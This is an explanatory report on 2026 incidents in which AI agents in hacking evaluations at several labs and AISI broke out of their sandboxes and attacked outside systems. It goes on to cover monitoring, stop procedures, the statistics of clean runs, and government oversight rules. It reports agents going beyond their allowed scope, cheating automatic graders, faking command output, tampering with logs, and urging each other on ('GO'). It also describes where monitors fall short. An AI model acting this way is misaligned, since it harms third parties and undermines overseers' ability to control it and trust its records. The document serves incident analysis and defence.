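The setup errors were the easiest causes to prevent, because a simple connection test before the run would have found them. The test would not have found OpenAI's unknown flaws, so stopping those agents depended on a second barrier or on staff ending the run on June 27. It also would not have found a fault in AISI's network, which worked as its staff intended.

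The long delays at Irregular show that quiet failures can go undetected for months. OpenAI's agents were easier to notice because they crashed a service and attacked a company that was watching its systems. Claude's intrusions drew little notice and remained hidden until Anthropic searched old transcripts. The affected companies could not respond in time, because two months passed in Google's case and seven in Anthropic's oldest one.

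Unsolved tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to succeed. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, though an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if OpenAI let them work for longer. Hard tasks and long runs are both useful for measuring a model's full ability, so testers can't simply avoid them.

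In some of AISI's runs, agents acted against outsiders even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks don't explain every such case.

Communication between agents made OpenAI's incident much larger, because one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, took part between July 7 and 13 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt and the other investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days working together to make the automatic scorer accept the results, and some tried to tamper with logs. In Anthropic's cases, each Claude agent worked alone.

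### Were these evaluators' errors or evidence about the models?

Anthropic initially described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Google likewise said that Gemini's behavior was not misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that Anthropic's incidents were a problem with the supply of tests rather than four independent failures by models.

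There is a good case for this view. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model is instructed to attack something. Anthropic's instructions falsely said there was no internet access and did not list which systems Claude was allowed to attack. A security professional given the same instructions might also take the first unfamiliar server for part of the exercise. Anthropic still believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

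OpenAI's later experiments, though preliminary, also suggest that the stripped-down configuration made its models much more likely to attack systems outside the task. When the company gave the models the tools and instructions that it uses in its commercial coding product, this tendency fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

The strongest evidence against this view comes from Anthropic, which withdrew its first interpretation after studying the transcripts more closely. That interpretation had relied too heavily on Claude's statements that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's new assessment found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

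Anthropic reached this conclusion partly through experiments on the Mythos 5 run. In one, its researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run on its own, without the preceding history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The model could recognize the real internet but rarely did so once it was pursuing its plan.

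The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. In some replays, they added stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to about 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original plan in every replay only when a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

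Better instructions would have helped, but not reliably. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three steps since the reminder. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a warning at the start could easily have lost its effect.

The models also differed. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that it had no permission, it attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented most of the harm in its case. The internal research model stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most replays, so its stopping may have been luck. The same could be true of Gemini's three stops, which Google could check by replaying those runs in the same way.

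In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time in the same set-up. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI's incident is even harder to blame on evaluators alone, because the agents broke through a barrier rather than using an internet connection left open by mistake. OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training, in which a model receives a reward when an automatic grader accepts its answer. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the hidden original and copied it. The grader accepted the copy, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that such behavior became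 more common during the training runs that led to the research model. The company called the incident a ["warning shot"](#) for itself and the world.

 In the same statement, OpenAI said that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

In July, AISI said that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, Axios reported. Most cheating, such as Kimi K3's search for answers, harms nobody outside the test. It becomes dangerous when the answers are on someone else's computer and the model is good enough at hacking to get them.

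Evaluators were therefore to blame for the agents in Irregular's environment getting online, but not for much of what the agents did next. A setup error can expose a stranger's server to an agent, but it doesn't explain why the agent continues after recognizing that the server is real, or why one model does so more often than another under the same conditions.

Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing anything beyond its assigned exercises, and AISI's agents were trying to solve the task they had been given, so the incidents don't show that the models had hidden aims. AISI is still unsure when its agents recognized that they were affecting the real world. The incidents also don't show how often customers would see such behavior, because the commercial versions have safeguards that the tested versions lacked. But test sites routinely combine reduced safeguards with difficult tasks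 and long runs, so their operators have to plan for similar behavior.

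## Watching a run and stopping it

When a barrier fails, the damage depends largely on how long the agent keeps working before someone stops the run. In the 2026 incidents, most of that time passed before anyone knew the run needed to be stopped.

### What the monitors watch

Network traffic shows which outside systems a test contacts and how much data it sends. On July 28, this kind of monitoring alerted AISI to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent would have trouble altering these records if other machines collect them. But they reveal little about the agent's purpose, since downloading a permitted tool can look much like downloading stolen answers.

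Machine activity includes logins, new accounts and attempts to take control of the host. OpenAI's alert on July 19 was about unusual use of login identities connected with its software store. The company is now adding sensors to its hosts, along with decoys that no legitimate job needs to touch. Decoys should cause few false alarms, but they catch only agents that come across them.

Monitors can also check the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends, against what the test allows. OpenAI's commercial coding product uses a second model to review risky commands before they run. When OpenAI tried this reviewer on runs from the July incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, according to preliminary results in the company's technical report.

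The agent's written reasoning can give the earliest warning, because a model often writes down a plan before carrying it out. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on. But written reasoning can also mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that it doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company designs its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. The problem may be growing, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

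OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity. Detectors check this activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. The company requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in training by trial and reward. A public agency that tests a model on the developer's servers can't install such detectors itself, so it has to ask the developer to run them and share the alerts.

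Supervising a run depends on accurate records. Greenblatt and the other investigators of the July incident found that more than 7% of the transcripts they studied contained faked output, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they saw were small trials. Agents also changed some logs they had access to, but the investigators didn't see them alter the original transcripts. A site should therefore send its records to a computer that the agents can't write to, and compare the transcripts with the network and host records.

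### Monitoring built for the test

General security monitoring covers a whole organization and looks for signs of an intruder. It is poorly suited to a hacking test because the agent is supposed to act like an intruder. OpenAI's responders traced the June 27 scanning to a hacking evaluation, which may have made it seem less alarming.

Monitoring built around what a test permits can treat a scan of the practice network as normal and a scan of the neighboring network as a reason to stop. AISI had no such monitoring in July and acknowledged that it could have flagged or blocked the agents' behavior sooner. A timeline of the most serious run, taken from AISI's technical paper and reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours, so even hourly checks of the agent's actions would have provided more than 30 chances to catch the behavior.

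Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the incident and improving its search for that kind of behavior, so the result doesn't show how well the system would catch new kinds of behavior.

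### From an alert to a decision

OpenAI's rules after the incident set out what should happen once the monitoring system has picked up concerning activity:

1. The system notifies security and research staff. The goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people it pages may end the experiment.
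3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers within a short time, software will end the evaluation. In August, OpenAI was still building this step. Its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

The third rule makes the biggest difference because it counts uncertainty as a reason to pause a run. In June, before this rule was in place, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

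Even if everyone follows the rules, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system detects its activity, because the alert can take 30 minutes to arrive and the staff have another 30 to decide. The activity may also have begun long before the system detected it. The deadline for pausing applies only to the most severe alerts, so if the system had ranked the June scanning as minor, nobody would have had to pause the run.

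False alarms are the main argument against stopping by default. Suppose one of a site's 10,000 runs goes badly wrong. A monitor that catches the bad run but also flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. Staff who have dismissed dozens of alerts may well dismiss the one that matters, and a site that stopped all its work at every alert would get little done.

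A site can limit the disruption by pausing only the flagged run at first. If the alert turns out to be false, the run can continue with little harm done. Staff should stop every related run if they can't tell which one caused the alert, or if agents may have communicated between runs. Agents on OpenAI's message board came from many separate runs, so pausing one run would not have stopped the others.

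### AISI's hour

AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert. It ended the runs, isolated the machines and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. Over the following hours and days, staff checked all 122 runs, with software scanning the transcripts and experts reading them.

OpenAI was much slower to respond on July 19, taking more than five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs. AISI had an easier job because it had one evaluation to deal with and the people who ran it were available that morning. OpenAI was running tests on a far larger scale, and only later connected its alert to the hacking evaluation.

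The AI Security Institute (AISI) promised three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen, and better-designed evaluations. AISI says it had made all three by October 1. Blocking an action automatically is faster than waiting for a person to decide, and it may let a useful run continue. It works best for clear violations, such as contact with a forbidden address. A person still has to judge less obvious cases, such as a polite message to a stranger that is part of a deception. AISI's incident report includes no deadline for that judgment, so adding OpenAI's 30-minute limit would be useful.

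### A model procedure

The procedure below draws on both organizations' changes and on the voluntary practices that NIST and two other federal agencies published in October. No agency has adopted it in this form.

1. Agree on the stop conditions before the run. They should include contact with any address that isn't on the permitted list, use of an account or password that the task didn't supply, and communication between separate runs. Failure of a monitor should also count. The federal practices call for shutdown policies covering monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA.

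2. Name a person with stop authority for every hour of the run, and a deputy. Whoever appoints them, they need a control that they can operate themselves, and staff should try it out before the run. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of work. Permission to go beyond the agreed limits must never come through a channel that agents can write to. In July, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

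3. Stop by default. The run pauses if the person in charge can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If neither the person nor the deputy answers within a few minutes, software pauses it.

4. Isolate the machines. Staff should cut the network connections of every machine that the agent could have reached, cancel any passwords it could have found, and check services shared with other tests. On July 19, agents in a separate run at OpenAI regained administrator access to the software store by using material that earlier agents had left there.

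5. Preserve the records before rebuilding anything. Investigators need the transcripts, logs and disks, as well as the exact model. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, argues that each evaluation should leave a "receipt". It should let the evaluator work out months later whether a particular run used a faulty configuration, which would have been useful to the developers whose models Irregular tested.

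6. Tell affected parties the same day, even if the investigation has barely begun. The notice should give the times, the accounts involved and any passwords the agent obtained, so that the owner can replace them. The site should also work with the owner to remove whatever the agent left behind. AISI did this with GitHub, which helped it remove material and notify the users its agent had contacted.

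7. Agree on the conditions for restarting. Staff should be able to explain what the agent did and how it was able to do it. They should also check that the monitors, logs, network limits and stop controls work. Under the federal practices, a test resumes only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. One person should be able to stop a run, but restarting it should take the agreement of several, including someone whose work doesn't depend on the results.

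Pausing a run is usually better than ending it, because pausing preserves the contents of the machine's memory for investigators. If the agent is still doing harm and staff can't cut its connections, they should end the run, even though this loses evidence.

### Where the time went in July

The table applies this procedure to OpenAI's published timeline. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time, and the right-hand column is inference.

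| Date and time | What happened | What the procedure would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Pause the runs; tell the people responsible for incident response |
| June 27 | An alert led to a hacking evaluation; the run continued | Pause within 30 minutes; examine the software store |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the store, rebuilt it and resumed testing | No restart until staff could explain the agents' messages and had tried to get out through the new store |
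| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reached the internet again | Pause as soon as a monitor noticed the forbidden connection |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool raised an alert | Pause by 12:33 |
| July 19, 14:43 | Agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including passwords for security tools | Run already paused |
| July 19, 15:59 | Agents took full control of a host | Run already paused |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation | Investigation already under way |

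The agents had internet access for about 11 days and 12 hours before the alert on July 19. OpenAI took another 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. Even an instant response to the alert would have come six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

A pause by 12:33 could still have protected OpenAI's own systems, because the agents read the secrets and took over the host in the last few hours, after the alert. But the staff would have had to know which runs to pause, or else pause every evaluation that could have caused the alert.

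June 27 was a better opportunity to pause, because stopping that day might have revealed the agents' control of the store a week earlier. It would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents responsible came from later runs and escaped through a different flaw. The conditions for restarting would have mattered more, because testing resumed before the people leading the response understood how agents had been using the store.

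Stopping the models also took longer than the timeline suggests. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. To be sure it has stopped a model, a site needs a complete list of where the model's copies are running.

The table was compiled with hindsight. Staff on duty in June could not have known which of their alerts would later appear in an incident report, so the procedure requires them to pause when they are uncertain and doesn't depend on their recognizing the important alert.

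### How many clean runs are enough?

After repairing a site, its operator may want to cite a series of runs without an incident. A simple calculation shows how much such a series can prove.

Let *p* be the chance that a run fails, for example because the agent acts against an outsider. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series, set this chance to 5%:

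(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a series this long with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
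| 122 | Above about 2.5% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% |

Even if none of the 122 runs in AISI's evaluation had failed, the institute could have ruled out only failure rates above roughly 2.5%. At that rate, a site would have about 25 failures in 1,000 runs.

The number of clean runs needed to show that a site is reliable depends on how many runs the site plans and how much risk its supervisors accept. If they want at most a 5% chance of any incident in 1,000 runs, the failure rate can be no higher than about one in 20,000, and showing this would take about 60,000 clean runs. Few public agencies could do that many for each new model, so most have to rely mainly on strong barriers and deliberate attempts to break them, using the count of clean runs as a check on overconfidence.

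The count is also valid only if the monitors would have caught any failure. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 122 apparently clean runs would rule out only rates above about 5%. Anthropic's first search of its old transcripts missed a run in which Claude had broken into outside systems, so an operator should test its monitors on known bad runs before counting any run as clean.

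Runs aren't independent when their agents share information, as OpenAI's did, so a thousand quiet runs on a connected system may provide much less evidence than the formula implies. Quiet runs also reveal little about a barrier if no agent tried to get past it, so the site needs attack tests to check the barrier.

### Why a new model restarts the count

A failure rate applies only to the combination of model, tools, instructions, time limits and network settings that was tested. If any of these changes, the old runs no longer reliably limit the new rate. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other models. The five models that took no forbidden actions had only 44 runs between them. If all 44 had used one model, they would have ruled out rates above about 7%. Split evenly, they give each model about nine runs, which rules out only rates above about 28%.

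Changing the configuration can matter just as much. OpenAI's models behaved much better with the instructions and tools from its commercial product, so a clean record with that set-up would be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a test with safeguards off. Misbehavior was also more common in longer runs, so it needs to be counted separately for them.

A repair also restarts the count. An operator who fixes a fault can't drop the failed run and add the earlier clean runs to the new total, because the earlier runs took place on the faulty system. If the operator leaves the fault in place, the failure has to stay in the calculation, and that one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or nearly 4% for 122 runs.

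This rule is hard to follow strictly because sites update their software often and a contractor may have only two or three days to test a new model. Supervisors can use earlier results to decide what to watch for, but they shouldn't present them as proof that the new combination is safe. The first runs of a new model should have the least outside access and the closest supervision, and staff should expand access or reduce supervision only after reading what the agent did.

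## What approval governments require today

A site that follows the procedures in the previous section does so by choice. The United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea all have rules or agreements that affect the testing of advanced AI, but none requires operators to get a license for the premises where they test frontier models. Their rules mostly concern the model itself or the product customers will use.

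### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The main American text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for early government access. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

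For a developer that takes part, the process has four steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model with the classified benchmark. The director of the NSA then decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
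3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer less and still comply with the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that these are calendar days and that the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order contains no such limit and leaves the threshold to the classified process.

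The threshold depends on what a model can do, so the government can't tell whether a model is covered until someone has tested it. That first test is a hacking test of a possibly dangerous model, so it needs containment too. The European Union and South Korea avoid this problem by using a much cruder measure of danger, the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before the model exists.

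Section 3 gives the developer some protection by subjecting government access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which address theft of the model and disclosure of company secrets. It sets no conditions for keeping a model from harming outsiders during the test, and it doesn't specify where the test should take place. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not qualify.

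### The clause on licensing

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

Under this clause, an agency can't cite section 3 as its authority for a compulsory license, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and an agency could still use its powers under other laws. The clause refers to models and doesn't mention test sites, but section 3 gives agencies no authority to license those either.

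The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court (section 5). A company harmed by a careless government test therefore could not sue under the order, though it might still have a claim under other laws.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is poorly suited to the accidents of 2026, because the main federal computer crime statute mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. That description fits a criminal who directs an agent better than a tester whose agent acts outside the test.

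### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the draft with the final order. The only other notable difference BGR found was that, under the final order, NIST is consulted through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly. An even earlier, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

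Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release. It leaves testers no time for a setup as long as o3's at Los Alamos, so they have to use a secure machine already in place or reach the model remotely on the developer's servers.

### What is known of the August framework

Officials finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and arranged to brief companies on August 4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House chose not to publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

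Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people familiar with the plans said that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the briefing. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen an early version but not the final one.

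Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, it changed less for the large developers than one might expect from its secrecy. A smaller company that nobody had briefed would have to decide whether to join without having read the framework.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had volunteered that the company had submitted its new Astra model. He called the process "productive" but did not say where the government tested Astra, how it isolated the model or whether the NSA director designated it as covered.

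### How CAISI's agreements fit in

CAISI's agreements with developers predate the order and are separate from it. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as "updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding. Such a memorandum usually records the two sides' intentions without giving either the right to sue the other. The new terms reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan.

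*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the original 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026, but the agreements still did not cover every frontier developer. Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major US developer had joined, but in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

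CAISI's testing is broader than section 3's, since it can also include biological and chemical risks and continue after a model's release. But CAISI can't decide whether a model is "covered", because the order reserves that decision for the NSA director.

The order also does not specify who will do the technical work. The Congressional Research Service lists this as unsettled, along with funding, since the order relies on existing budgets. Given their experience, CAISI's staff may well carry out some of the tests under the framework, but the order does not assign them this work.

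On June 5, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help industry improve the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and technical support. A developer could use that help to protect a test site, but the help is optional and is not an inspection.

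### The two models the government stopped

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a separate directive under export control law. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

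The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. It said a demonstration it had examined revealed only minor weaknesses of a kind found in other public models. On June 26 the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a Lutnick letter described in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its launch of GPT-5.6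 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

For almost three weeks, an American company could not sell a finished model without the government's permission. Section 3(c) did not prevent this because Commerce relied on export law instead. The framework is voluntary, but a developer may take part partly because it has seen what can happen otherwise.

Export controls can also interrupt a test, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. As written, the June directive would have cut off British government testers and any foreign engineer at an American contractor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A test site should know which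 of its staff a similar directive would exclude, especially if they include the person with authority to stop a test.

### The September accord

After agents from several companies broke into outside systems, the White House turned to the companies' own controls. On September 29, Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord was voluntary and added no regulatory requirements. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

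The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An independent outside auditor
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The first layer includes preventing models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). This comes closer to requiring containment than anything in section 3. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports. An auditor could therefore review only a company's written policies and not test whether its sandboxes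 block internet access.

The companies later agreed, on December 3, to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. By then they will also announce a process for internal controls meant to stop models from reaching systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

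A federal task force is studying how the government should handle AI. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to complete its work, so it should finish in February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study of risk from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three areas is "model control and accountability", which could include containment during tests.

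Some state laws are binding, but they require disclosure rather than approval. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, but developers don't need the state's permission to run a test.

### The European Union: sandboxes and approved trials

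The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model or product goes on the market. A developer can therefore run a hacking test on an unreleased model in Paris without needing approval under the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act regulates in two ways.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. A firm and the national authority agree on a plan, and the firm then develops or tests its product under the authority's supervision. If a serious risk appears and the firm can't reduce it, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently. The firm remains liable for harm to other people, but it won't face administrative fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. At the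 end, the authority gives the firm a report that can help show the product meets the rules.

The original deadline for the sandboxes was August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone it to August 2, 2027, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

Article 60 covers real-world tests, outside a sandbox, of certain high-risk products, such as programs that rank job applicants. The provider has to submit a test plan to the authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. The people involved usually have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time.

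This is the clearest case among the five jurisdictions of a public authority approving a particular AI test. It protects people who knowingly take part in a trial, such as the job applicants. It wasn't written for a closed hacking test, where the people at risk are strangers who are not supposed to come into contact with the model.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has separate powers over general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also report serious incidents, provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and evaluate the model, including with simulated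 attacks.

That last duty covers the buildings and machines that hold the model, but it is mainly meant to protect the model from attackers. The developer doesn't need approval for the premises before using them.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether the model complies with the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

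The Commission therefore has a legal right to insist on access, which CAISI and AISI lack. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Act sets no technical standard for isolating a model while the Commission's experts test it. If those experts tested a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off, they would face the same containment problems that AISI faced in July.

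### Britain: access by agreement

Britain has no equivalent of Article 92, so AISI still depends on developers' goodwill. Parliament has never passed an act setting out the institute's powers, and the institute still approves its dangerous tests internally.

The Labour government came to office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the existing voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government introduced no such bill in 2024 or 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 to create a general AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

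The government has put more effort into regulatory sandboxes. In October 2025 it proposed an "AI Growth Lab", where firms could test products while regulators relaxed particular rules.

A binding access law could require a company that does business in Britain to provide AISI with a model, but the American government could still forbid the export. The developer would then have to break one country's law or withdraw from the British market.

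### China: permission to offer a service

China comes closer than the others to requiring approval before release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices examine the service, and in practice a company waits for them to finish before launching, although officials call the process a filing.

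A 2024 technical document for these assessments, which later became the basis of a national standard, called for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Many of these risks concern political content, discrimination and false information. Part of the assessment used questions that a service should refuse, and the service had to refuse at least 95% of them. Testing with written questions requires little containment.

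The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer doesn't need approval under them to test an unreleased agent's hacking ability in its own laboratory. China's general cybersecurity and data laws still apply to the laboratory.

### South Korea: reporting without approval

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree identifies these models partly by whether their training used at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

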